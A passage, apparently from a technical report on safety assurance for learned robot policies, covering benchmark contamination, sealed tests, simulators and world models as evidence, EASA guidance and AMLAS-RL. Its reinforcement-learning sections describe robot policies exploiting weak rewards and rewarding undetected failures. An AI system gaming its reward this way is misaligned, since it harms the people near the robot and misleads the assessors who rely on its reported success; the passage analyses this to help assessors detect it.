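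Developers can also move the training data closer to the test. SimplerEnv is a simulated benchmark for policies that have usually trained on recordings of physical robots. Jiang and colleagues instead recorded 120 demonstrations in the simulator, under conditions very close to those of the official test, and trained a separate network with 22 million weights for each task. These networks succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, while X-VLA, which has 900 million weights and much broader training, succeeded in 92. Anyone comparing two scores therefore needs to know how close each developer's training data was to the test.

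### Blind comparisons at many sites

One way to keep test data independent is to create the test scenes on the day of the test. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies on the type of robot used for DROID. A server assigned each evaluator two policies and withheld their names so that the evaluator couldn't favour one. The evaluator arranged a scene, made up a task, ran both policies from nearly the same starting conditions and recorded which one did better. Developers couldn't tune their policies to these scenes in advance.

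After each of the 612 paired comparisons, the evaluators also ran the other five policies. The resulting 4,284 runs gave a reference ranking of all seven. Rankings from the paired comparisons matched this reference better than rankings from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. However, the paired comparisons had an advantage over the conventional test because they were not independent of the reference. They supplied 1,224 of its 4,284 runs, and the rest took place in the same scenes.

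Blind testing doesn't ensure that the test room is unfamiliar to the policy. The policies were trained on DROID, so an assessor would want to compare the test rooms with DROID's records of buildings. The method also ranks policies against each other, so the best of the seven may still drop too many parcels. Atreya and colleagues warn that developers may eventually over-optimise for tests of this kind, and say they haven't studied what happens if evaluators deliberately give false results.

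### Looking for overlap in the data

Checking for overlap is easiest when the developer has the complete training data. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) describes a study whose pretraining and test tasks had different ID numbers, but three of the test instructions also appeared in the pretraining data, in 22 of its 5,000 demonstrations (0.4%). The overlap is small, but a check of the ID numbers would have missed it. The pretraining and test scenes also shared a robot, a library of objects and the software that drew the images.

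A tester without access to the training data can do much less to keep the test data independent. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a simulated benchmark of 12 VLA policies, acknowledges that some of them may have been trained on its tasks, since nobody can fully verify their pretraining data.

Testers can avoid some of this uncertainty by using material newer than the model. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) does this for models that generate video of robots at work. Its test scenes come from DROID, a public dataset that a model might have trained on, so the study also tested one model on 30 scenes from a dataset released after that model. On scales from 0 to 1, the model's average ratings on the two sources differed by at most 0.032. This suggests that memorizing DROID didn't raise its ratings, but the newer scenes might have been easier, and there were only 30 of them.

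### A sealed test for the parcel arm

The depot has an advantage over most laboratories because it receives about 10,000 parcels a day that nobody has used for training. The firm can estimate the arm's ordinary success rate from a random sample of future parcels, with people kept out of the arm's reach. The 738 trials would use less than a tenth of one day's parcels. However, parcels from a single day share conditions such as the weather and a few large customers' packaging, so the firm should spread the trials over several weeks.

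A random sample will contain few difficult parcels, so the firm also needs a set like AMLAS's verification data, which a separate test team collects and withholds from the developers. The team should include no one who recorded demonstrations or trained the policy. If the firm wants to make claims about a second depot, the team should choose the depot and keep its identity secret until the policy is final.

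Before the test, the developers hand over the policy with its normalisation values, and the team records a hash of every file. The team also writes down the number of trials, the definition of a drop and the result that counts as a pass. A program chooses the position of each parcel, and the person scoring the trials doesn't know which version is running. The policy should run on a computer with no outside connection. In RoboArena, developers host their own policies on remote servers, so images of the test scenes pass through computers the developers control.

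The firm also has to limit how often it reuses the test. EASA warns that changing the data or training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set, so that the applicant needs a new one. The cost of reuse depends on how much the developers learn each time. Suppose they may submit five versions, one after another, and the team tells them only whether each passed. Every answer can send them in one of two directions, so they might end up submitting any of

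1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31

different policies. For K possible policies and a margin of 5 points that holds for all of them, the number of trials needed per version is

n = ln(40K) / (2 × 0.05²)

With K = 31, this gives 1,425 trials instead of 738. Reporting exact scores would create far more possible paths, so the same guarantee would take about 7,900 trials. The team should therefore report only a pass or a fail. If the developers need videos of the failures to fix the policy, the team can release them but should then retire those parcels and collect new ones.

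Finally, the team keeps a log of who accessed the test material, when, why and what they saw. The log has to include abandoned runs, since otherwise the firm could stop a test that was going badly and report only the next one. An assessor can compare the log with the dates of the policy's versions to see whether test results could have influenced training.

### What the sealed test can't rule out

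Locking the test parcels in a cupboard keeps them away from the firm's own developers, but it doesn't change what the backbone or the downloaded policy learned earlier. The backbone may have trained on thousands of pictures of a well-known retailer's boxes, and someone may have added recordings from a similar depot to the robot data without disclosing it.

That may not matter for the claim about this depot. If the same retailer's boxes are as common in service as in the test, the measured success rate is still correct, even if the policy succeeds only because it has seen them before. It becomes a problem when the firm uses the result to predict how the arm will handle something new. If the retailer redesigns its boxes, a policy that relied on the old design may start to drop them, and the sealed test would not have revealed that risk.

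The firm could check whether the policy depends on familiar designs by comparing its success rate on packaging introduced after its release with its rate on older packaging. With 200 picks of each and a success rate near 90%, a difference of up to about 6 percentage points could be due to chance, so the comparison would reveal only a strong dependence. New packaging also often resembles old packaging, so finding no difference wouldn't prove that the policy can handle an unfamiliar design.

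The sealed test also can't validate the supplier's benchmark scores. If the supplier won't disclose its training data, the firm can't tell whether those scores come from independent tests and should leave them out of its safety case.

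## Can simulated and generated data count as evidence?

The parcel firm needs about 30,000 real picks without a drop to support its limit of one drop in 10,000, and it has to repeat them whenever it changes the policy. A simulator could run that many picks overnight, with any mix of parcels and without putting anyone at risk.

The firm could use simulated episodes to train the policy or to test it. Errors in simulated training data may make the policy worse, but tests on the real arm can still reveal the damage. If the firm also relies on simulated tests, an error in the simulator carries over into the safety case.

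### EASA's position

EASA lets applicants fill gaps in collected data with synthetic data, but prefers a test set of real data, with synthetic data only as a supplement. The synthetic data may come from models, virtual sensors or digital twins (simulated copies of a particular system). For example, EASA considers it suitable to supplement a test set with synthetic data at or beyond an aircraft's safe flight limits. For the parcel arm, the equivalent might be synthetic data for a parcel twice as heavy as the gripper's rated load.

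EASA makes one exception, for surrogate models, which are networks that reproduce the output of a slower or larger calculation. A surrogate's test set may come entirely from the high-fidelity model it imitates. The MLEAP Consortium's collision-avoidance network, which copies lookup tables, is a likely example. The parcel firm can't claim this exception, even with a very good simulator of its depot, because its policy has to move real parcels and the simulator only approximates how they behave.

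Synthetic data also has to meet the data quality requirements. Episodes from a physics simulator are easy to trace, since the firm can regenerate them from the software version, the settings and the random seed. Accuracy is harder to ensure. If simulated soft bags behave like stiff boxes, 500 episodes of them would fill a gap in the coverage count while teaching the policy the wrong grip.

### Demonstrations that nobody recorded

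A program can make training data by multiplying human demonstrations. It cuts a demonstration into segments, such as reaching for a cup and carrying it to a shelf. It then shifts each segment to fit new object positions, replays the result in a physics simulator and keeps the attempts that succeed. *GR00T N1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes producing 780,000 episodes in 11 hours, the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. However, a program can turn ten demonstrations into 10,000 without adding a new way to grip a cup. The copies are far from independent, so for some purposes they may provide little more evidence than the original ten.

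Another method generates the episode as a video. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a video model on recordings of a robot, then gave it a starting image and an instruction. The model generated a video of the robot doing the task, and a second network estimated the actions that would have produced the movement. For a humanoid robot with real demonstrations of only picking and placing, adding the generated data raised the success rate from 11.2% to 43.2% on new behaviours and from 0% to 28.5% in new surroundings.

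When NVIDIA's researchers added generated videos to a limited set of real demonstrations for a humanoid, its success rate rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed simulated and real demonstrations and reported an average improvement of 38% on real tasks, even though the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones. Developers have since built generated worlds that a policy can act in. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes one intended for both training and evaluation.

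These results justify training on synthetic data in the same way that a comparison with a locally trained policy would justify using the pool, but they don't make the data representative of a depot. Generated video has the further weakness that each action label is an estimate of a movement no robot made. An assessor would want to know how accurate those estimates are on real recordings, where the true commands are known.

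### Rebuilding the test scene

A physics simulator describes each object by properties such as shape, mass and friction. It calculates forces and movements over many small time steps and draws the images that the policy receives. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, used this approach to build SIMPLER, the benchmark that the previous section called SimplerEnv.

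They tried to reduce the differences between simulation and reality in both control and appearance. To match the robot's control, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated gripper followed the recorded path. To match the images, they placed a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. Appearance strongly affected some policies. One never succeeded at a task with the arm's original simulated colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions.

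Across three groups of tasks on one robot, the average correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.924. The correlation was only 0.308 between real success rates and how closely a policy's actions matched those in held-back recordings. In a separate drawer experiment, simulated and real success rates still differed by an average of 13.6 percentage points with the best image matching. Li and colleagues say they aim to preserve the relative performance of policies in simulation and don't intend to replace real tests.

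The simulator's accuracy also varies between policies. *AutoEval* (2025) found that the Open-π0 policy performed very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an aubergine in a sink, but often succeeded on the real robot. A firm would therefore have to validate its simulator again for each new policy.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made it much easier to copy a particular room into a simulator. A user films the scene for two to five minutes, and software reconstructs its appearance from many small coloured discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. The software also extracts solid surfaces for the physics simulator, and a separate model creates 3D objects from photographs. Each scene takes the user less than 20 minutes of work. Unlike SIMPLER's photographic backgrounds, the reconstruction can supply images for a moving wrist camera.

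Jain and colleagues tested policies in six real scenes and their simulated copies, with 20 real runs and 50 simulated runs per policy in each scene. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, and was 0.81 in the worst scene. The scores included partial credit for progress through a task, so they don't translate directly into failure rates. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on the LIBERO benchmark, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

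PolaRiS fine-tuned every policy on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data before the simulated tests, because the original versions didn't give reliable rankings in simulation. The fine-tuning was meant to accustom the policies to simulated images and used separate scenes from the tests, but it also changed the policies' weights. To use the test results as evidence, the parcel firm would have to install the fine-tuned version on its arm or justify applying the results to a different policy.

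Jain and colleagues also ran a test that separates errors in the images from errors in the physics. Feeding a policy simulated images while the real robot moved reduced its performance by about 25%. Feeding it real images while the robot followed simulated movements caused no drop. The second result is reassuring about the simulated arm movement, but it doesn't validate the simulator for every kind of contact. The six scenes contained mainly rigid objects, the simulator used default contact settings, and they warn that soft objects and complex contact remain difficult. Soft objects matter here because many of the parcels most likely to fall are soft bags.

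### Testing inside a generated video

A world model is a network that predicts the next camera images from the current images and the robot's actions. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the resulting images, and the policy uses them to choose its next action. Nobody has to specify the friction of a bag, because the model learns from recordings how things move. However, it has no explicit rule that prevents a parcel from disappearing in the generated images.

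*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) adapted Google's Veo video model to generate four matching camera views of a two-armed robot. The team compared eight versions of a policy on 80 scene-instruction combinations. The video model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The team also edited the starting images to add distracting toys, change the background or introduce an unfamiliar object. For one policy, the video model correctly predicted that a new object to pick up would reduce performance the most and distractors the least.

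Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and people judged the outcomes. Contact with small objects remained a problem, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. *PlayWorld* (2026) tries to simulate contact better by training a world model on a robot's unsupervised play. Its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.88, based on 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy.

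Other models err towards predicting success. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a recording in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton, while the world model's video shows a clean lift with no visual flaw to alert a reviewer. The paper's explanation is that the model was trained mostly on successful attempts and generated the usual outcome.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this kind of error by comparing generated videos with a physics simulator. Its baseline model showed successes where grasps had failed, and its success rates differed from the simulator's by an average of 12.92 percentage points over 24 conditions. Further training reduced the average difference to 7.08 points. The overall bias was then only 0.42 points, because overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. With 240 trials divided equally among the conditions, the figures correspond to nine extra successes in some conditions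 and eight missing successes in others. The parcel firm could get a similarly good average from a simulator that overestimated success with soft bags and underestimated it with boxes.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983 for six policies over 540 evaluations, but on an easier problem than running a policy in a generated world. Its world model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policy didn't have to react to the generated images. A language model then judged whether each video showed success. The result is useful evidence that the world model can predict the effects of actions, but the test leaves out the feedback that can turn one small visual error into a series of wrong movements.

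### What a high correlation means

Most of these studies use the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely a graph of real against simulated success follows a straight line. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, whatever its slope or position. Suppose three versions of the parcel policy drop 1%, 2% and 3% of parcels in the depot, while the simulator predicts 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.03%. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is perfect, but each version drops 100 times as many parcels as predicted. The best version would meet the firm's limit in simulation but drop 100 times as many parcels as the limit allows in the depot.

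Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the policies. It treats all swaps between neighbours alike, even though swapping two nearly equal policies does less harm than choosing a much worse one. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order]

Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and the bracket is 1 if the simulator ranks the two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If four policies succeed 90%, 80%, 78% and 10% of the time and the simulator swaps the middle two, the MMRV is (0 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0) / 4 = 0.01. If the third policy's real success rate were 40%, the same swap would give an MMRV of 0.2.

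*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends using all three measures because they serve different purposes. None checks the absolute failure rate. They can also be imprecise, because the relevant sample size is the number of policies. With four policies, a Pearson correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value from about −0.45 to almost 1, by a standard approximation. *H2RBench* (2026) combines results from several tasks because rankings of only four methods per task are unstable.

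Developers can learn more by measuring the error directly. *PiL-World* (2026) reports the absolute difference between real and predicted success rates, and how long each video runs before the first obvious hallucination. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) includes a policy's risk profile in what a world model should preserve, although its main measure is still a correlation.

A world model can also match the real success rate while predicting the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) gives an example in which the robot fails while placing an object, but the world model predicts a failure while carrying it. In a depot, a placing failure might leave a parcel crooked in its bin, while a carrying failure might drop it on someone's foot. The benchmark also finds pairs of similar conditions with sharply different success rates and checks whether the world model predicts the difference. This check would be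 a good way to test whether a simulator captures the conditions in which the parcel arm becomes unsafe.

### Correcting simulated results with real trials

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots. The tester runs n trials both on the real robot and in simulation, under matching conditions, and another N trials in simulation alone. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

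estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

Here f is a simulated result and y is a real one. The first average is over the extra simulations, and the second is over the pairs and corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose 58% of the extra simulated picks succeed. If the 100 pairs contain 60 simulated successes and 50 real ones, the correction is −10 percentage points and the estimate is 48%.

The precision depends on how often the simulator gets individual trials right. With a success rate near 50%, one real trial has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so 100 real trials alone have a standard error of √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05. For a pair, y − f is 0 if the results agree and 1 or −1 if they don't. If the simulator has no net bias, the variance of this difference equals the proportion of disagreements, q. Adding 5,000 simulated trials gives

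standard error = √(q / 100 + 0.25 / 5,000)

| Agreement on paired trials | Standard error | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation used | 0.050 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.050 | 98 |
| 80% | 0.045 | 122 |
| 95% | 0.023 | 455 |

An 80% agreement rate adds the equivalent of only 22 real trials. Running millions more simulations would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

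Badithela and colleagues found similarly modest savings on a real arm. They trained one policy to put a tomato on a plate, then tested it with about 120 other objects. Using 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, they narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved more than 25% of the real trials. With a version of π0, they saved more than 20% of the real trials when the correlation between paired results was 0.59. When they left out the most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit.

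That failure is useful because a poor simulator makes the correction uncertain, which keeps the confidence interval from becoming misleadingly narrow. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same method with scenes rebuilt by Gaussian splatting, which suggests that the parcel firm could apply it to a digital copy of its depot.

The guarantee holds only if the paired trials and the extra simulations come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They took their extra objects from a separate digital library and removed unsuitable ones. If the parcel firm's pairs reflected its normal mix of parcels but its extra simulations contained only neat boxes, the correction would not remove the resulting bias.

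The method also offers little help with the firm's drop limit. At one drop in 10,000, the outcome of a real trial has a variance of only about 0.0001, so the simple formula improves on real trials alone only if simulated and real outcomes disagree in fewer than about one paired pick in 10,000. A hundred pairs without a disagreement rule out only disagreement rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. The firm would need tens of thousands of real picks to show that its simulator's disagreement rate was low enough.

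### Validating the simulator for a particular claim

The firm should decide what it wants to claim before it compares the simulator with the depot, because some claims need much less accuracy than others.

| Claim | Evidence about the simulator |
|---|---|
| The new policy is better than the old one | It ranked earlier versions correctly, including versions with similar success rates |
| Dim light causes more drops | It predicts the change in drop rate when the depot's lights are lowered |
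| The arm succeeds on about 90% of picks | A random sample of paired trials corrects the simulated rate |
| The arm drops at most one parcel in 10,000 | Almost as much real testing as the claim would need without a simulator |
| The arm won't hit a person | Measured human movements and reactions, plus physical tests of the protective system |

If the firm adjusts the simulator to match its real trials, it needs new trials for the validation. It should also keep the simulator under version control and repeat the paired trials whenever the policy, the gripper or the simulator changes.

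When checking simulated contact, the firm should compare more than the final outcome. It could weigh its parcels, measure their surface friction, and record the gripper's force and when a bag begins to slip. It could then check whether the simulated bag slips at the same force and in the same direction. Simulation inputs are usually much rougher than these measurements. Li and colleagues took some material densities from a language model or a web search, which was reasonable for ranking policies but wouldn't support a claim about when a torn bag falls.

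Simulated people are harder to validate because real people react to the arm. A worker may pull a hand away, reach in to save a falling parcel, or grow careless after a month without an accident. The firm could record workers' movements with a barrier between them and the arm, but the barrier might change how they behave. A simulated person who always steps back would make the arm look safer than it is. The firm could add sudden reaches and slow reactions to the simulation, but it would have to estimate how common they are to calculate an injury rate.

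Simulation is more convincing when it reveals a danger than when it reveals none. When the Gemini Robotics Team gave a policy the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" in an edited scene, the generated video showed the gripper touching a human hand. The researchers then reproduced the unsafe behaviour on a real robot with props. This gave them direct evidence of the hazard, so the accuracy of the original video no longer mattered. A thousand generated videos without contact would be much weaker evidence of safety, since the model might have failed to generate the movement that causes an injury.

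## What takes the place of a dataset in reinforcement learning?

The parcel arm's policy learned by copying people, so an assessor can at least ask to see the demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a policy instead learns by trial and error, in a simulator or on a real robot. It takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. Training gradually adjusts the policy's weights to increase the reward it collects.

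Imitation learning reduces an error summed over a fixed set of recorded moments. Reinforcement learning looks for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over episodes. The policy produces those episodes, so every change to θ also changes the data.

Suppose the firm lets its arm practise on 1,000 parcels, retrains the policy, and repeats this twice. If the success rates in the three rounds are 50%, 70% and 90%, the stored attempts contain 900 failures, or 30%, although the policy used in the third round fails only 10% of the time. Many early attempts show parcels where a clumsy policy left them, and the finished policy may rarely see such scenes. The firm could not have verified a complete dataset before training began, because the later attempts came from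 retrained policies. Some training programs discard each batch of experience after using it, so any data left at the end is a by-product of training.

Practice does have one advantage over demonstrations. It shows the policy the consequences of its own mistakes, such as a nudged box.

### What developers can specify

Developers can control how the policy generates its data, even though they can't fix that data in advance. The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical trial in which a learned policy recommends turns and altitude changes to a human controller. The policy trains in a simulator built from records of more than 20 million flights. Its reward combines terms for keeping aircraft apart, keeping them near their routes, and avoiding excessive or oscillating commands. For an audit, the developers would document the sectors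 and traffic conditions in the simulations, each version of the policy, and their reasons for choosing the reward and its weights.

A developer can also specify the scenarios in which the policy practises. EASA describes a scenario for the whole system as a sequence of actions that responds to a triggering event and aims to complete a task. It wants scenarios to include degraded operation. One scenario for the parcel arm might begin when a bag tears during a lift, and another when the wrist camera fails.

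Before training starts, the developer should choose the stopping rule and decide how many copies of the policy to train, each with a different random seed. The developer should log each episode's policy version, seed, simulator settings, reward and outcome. Even with these records, small rounding differences can grow during a rerun and produce a different policy, so the developer should also archive the checkpoints.

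### What EASA covers so far

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper excludes reinforcement learning from its guidance on learning assurance, but its safety, security and ethics assessments do not distinguish between types of learning. A developer can therefore define the users, tasks and operational domain in the same way as for a supervised model. EASA also mentions the completeness and representativeness of "data or scenarios", which suggests that scenarios might take the place of a dataset.

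EASA's proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, but the announcement gives no requirements for it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports second-hand that the opening chapters of Issue 03 place the burden of trust on the training data, the scenarios or the knowledge base. If the detailed objectives follow that wording, reinforcement learning developers would have to justify their scenarios much as other developers justify their data.

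Binding rules for reinforcement learning will take longer. EASA's first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that in September 2026 EASA had not yet responded to comments on that proposal, although the comment period had closed in March.

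### Learning after approval

Issue 02 also excludes online learning, in which a model's weights keep changing in service, and covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. This matters for any robot that its maker expects to improve on the job, because a test result applies to one set of weights. If the parcel arm changed its weights after every pick, the 30,000 picks needed to support its drop limit would each test a different policy. With nightly updates, each version would complete about 10,000 picks, and the firm couldn't combine three versions' results to support a claim about the last one.

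The firm could instead collect experience with a frozen policy, retrain it offline, test the new version and then release it. With one release a month, testing would take three days a month. But freezing the weights wouldn't by itself bring the arm within the scope of Issue 02, because the offline training might still be reinforcement learning.

The firm might try to avoid the exclusion by keeping only successful picks and fine-tuning on them as if they were demonstrations. This is supervised learning in form, but the policy has produced its own examples, and the rule for choosing them acts as a reward. A developer using this method should answer the same questions about how it generated the data and defined success.

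*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Issue 03 allows "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data before it is fully deployed. At the depot, a new policy could propose movements while the old one controlled the arm. The firm could compare these proposals with the old policy's movements, but it wouldn't see how the new policy recovers from its own mistakes, because the new policy would never control the arm.

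### AMLAS-RL stage by stage

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* presents York's AMLAS-RL, which keeps the six stages of AMLAS and changes the parts that assume a dataset. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal in a space with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The policy receives 48 range-sensor readings and sets the speed of two wheels. The vehicle has enough energy for 250 timesteps.

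In Stage 1, the researchers set three requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. Because the policy controls the whole vehicle, the researchers carry these requirements into Stage 2 unchanged, but they warn the engineers that the second and third may conflict with reaching the goal.

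Stage 3 changes the most. The four data properties now apply mainly to the simulator and the way the policy practises in it:

| Property | What it means in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The simulator reproduces real-world dynamics |
| Completeness | The simulator adequately covers the operating environment |
| Relevance | The simulated inputs match those the deployed system will receive |
| Balance | Training encourages exploration and returns to earlier states where appropriate |

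Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three datasets. Under the training plan, the vehicle first trains for 500 episodes, and the simulator places every object at random. An episode ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, collides or has used 500 timesteps. This limit is twice what the energy supply allows, to encourage exploration. The internal test plan consists of 1,000 random trials. A separate team again keeps the verification plan from the developers. This plan adds 250 trials that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, with probabilities estimated from 5,000 further trials.

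In Stage 4, the developers design the reward, train the policy and run the internal tests. The verification team carries out its plan in Stage 5. The results were:

| Measure | Requirement | Internal test | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
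| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The researchers conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend returning to Stage 3, which Hawkins and colleagues allow after a failed verification.

With 1,000 trials, a success rate near 60% can vary by about 3 percentage points by chance, so a score of 60.2% doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The 57.6% score has a margin of about 6 points, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is below 60% either. For unsafe zones, an average of 23.48 timesteps proves that at least one mission exceeded 20, but an average of 15.51 doesn't prove that none did. The mathematical model can't resolve these uncertainties, because its probabilities are estimates from the same simulator.

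Stage 6 would test the policy within the complete system, but the vehicle didn't get that far. The researchers say the log would have to cover sequences of behaviour, not just single wrong outputs, because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. The log might show, for instance, that the vehicle has learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its cargo. If the log shows a dangerous action, the developers could add a shield, a program that replaces that action with a predefined safe one.

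The order of the stages in AMLAS-RL creates a problem because developers set the data requirements in Stage 3, before they design the reward in Stage 4, and the reward influences which situations the policy explores. AMLAS-RL acknowledges this overlap and leaves it to future work. A developer following the method should therefore check the Stage 3 properties again after training.

### A wrong reward with perfect coverage

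Suppose the firm gives its arm one point for each parcel that reaches the right bin and takes away ten points for each drop. A careful policy sorts 500 parcels an hour and drops one in 10,000. A hasty policy handles 600 an hour and drops one in 100. Their average scores per hour are

careful: 499.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 499.45

hasty: 594 − 10 × 6 = 534

Training would favour the hasty policy, which drops 100 times as many parcels as the firm's limit allows. The careful policy would score higher only if the penalty exceeded about 16 points. No coverage check would detect this problem, because the penalty would still be too low even if the arm practised with every type of parcel in every kind of light and the program calculated each reward correctly.

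*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* warns that such a policy is consistently wrong in ways that are hard to detect by explaining its decisions. An explanation may accurately show that the policy is pursuing its reward. The trial's best protection is that certified assessors grade the policy on the competencies they expect of human trainees, so a high reward isn't enough to pass.

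In the AMLAS-RL example, the mismatch between reward and requirement is subtler. The requirement limits the vehicle to 20 timesteps in unsafe zones per mission, but the reward deducts the same 0.1 points for each of these timesteps, including those over the limit. A policy can therefore gain by crossing a zone for 30 timesteps if this gets it to the goal. The published reward formula also has a sign error. It defines the collision penalty as −10 and then subtracts it, which would add 10 points for each collision. The low collision rate suggests that the researchers' code has the correct sign.

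The formal check has a similar error. In the paper, state 2 is a collision and state 3 is arrival at the goal, but the printed formulas require state 2 in at least 60% of missions and state 3 in at most 10%. Again, the results suggest that the researchers ran the intended check. A reader can find both mistakes by comparing the formulas with the written requirements, but running more trials would not correct them.

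Developers can rely less on penalties by using a constrained Markov decision process, which maximises reward while keeping a separate expected cost below a limit. The firm could count drops as the cost and set the limit at one in 10,000 picks, so that extra speed couldn't compensate for extra drops. It would still have to define a drop correctly and measure a very rare event during training.

### A walking controller trained in simulation

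Suppose another firm trains a four-legged robot to carry parcels across the depot's yard. A network receives the robot's joint angles, body tilt and commanded speed, and sets new joint positions 50 times a second. The developers run 4,000 simulated robots at once and update the network every 24 steps. After 1,500 updates, the robots have taken 144 million control steps, equivalent to about 33 days of walking, which is too many for anyone to usefully inspect one by one.

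The developers use domain randomisation, which means that the simulator draws new physical conditions for each episode. Training then maximises the average reward over a chosen distribution p of conditions ξ:

max over θ: E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

This distribution works as a data specification, and the developers could write it like this:

| Parameter | Expected in the yard | Range in training |
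|---|---|---|
| Friction between foot and ground | 0.4–0.9 | 0.3–1.1 |
| Load | 0–8 kg | 0–10 kg |
| Motor strength | 90–100% of the rated value | 80–110% |
| Delay between sensing and movement | 5–20 ms | 0–30 ms |
| Change in speed from a sideways push | Up to 0.5 m/s | Up to 1 m/s |

An assessor can compare these ranges with the ODD without examining any episodes. The training distribution is deliberately wider than the ODD, and so unrepresentative of it, to make the controller robust. The test distribution should follow the ODD, with separate tests at its limits.

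Sampling each parameter across its full range doesn't guarantee enough practice with difficult combinations. If each episode lasts 20 seconds, training includes 144,000 episodes. With independent, uniform draws, about 144 of these combine the slipperiest tenth of the friction range with the heaviest tenth of loads and the weakest tenth of motor strengths. If the delay and push must also be in their worst tenths, the expected number falls to 1.4, and the combination has a 24% chance of never occurring. The developers can draw dangerous combinations more often, but they should record the change in the specification.

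The specification also has to define when each parameter can change. If the simulator draws friction once per episode, the logs would include every friction value but never a change that makes a robot slip, such as a step from dry concrete onto ice. The specification can't vary anything the simulator leaves out, such as a loose paving stone, so the firm still needs trials on the real robot and evidence that the simulator is accurate enough.

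### A VLA policy that learns from its own picks

The parcel firm could use real experience to improve its VLA policy. The company Physical Intelligence did this with π*0.6, announced in 2025, which it trained on demonstrations, the robots' own attempts and corrections by human operators. At the depot, the arm might practise at night, when nobody is within reach.

One way to learn from such attempts is to train a second network to predict the probability V that the pick will succeed from the present moment. If R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the advantage of the actions that followed is

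A = R − V

If the network predicts a 70% chance of success, a successful pick has an advantage of 0.3 and a failed one −0.7. The developers then train the policy to prefer actions with a positive advantage. This is a crude way to judge individual actions, because a bad action that the arm later corrects can still get a positive advantage.

Annotation matters again here because a person or a system has to decide which picks succeeded. Suppose the arm fails in 500 of 10,000 attempts and a camera-based checker misses 100 of those failures. The damage may be small if the missed failures are random, but if they all show a bag hanging over the edge of a bin, which looks correct from above, training will reward that behaviour and could make it more common. The firm should have people check a sample of apparent successes, viewing some from a different camera angle.

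The firm also needs to record which version of the policy made each attempt and when a person took control. Without these records, an assessor can't tell whether a rare condition appeared only in attempts by an early version. Even with the new data, the firm still needs evidence about the pooled demonstrations and the backbone, because practice starts from what the policy learned from them.

EASA's data requirements apply to the two robots in different ways:

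| Requirement | Walking controller | Parcel arm learning from real picks |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | **New form:** simulated sensors and motors match the real ones | **Translates:** the same arm, cameras and belt |
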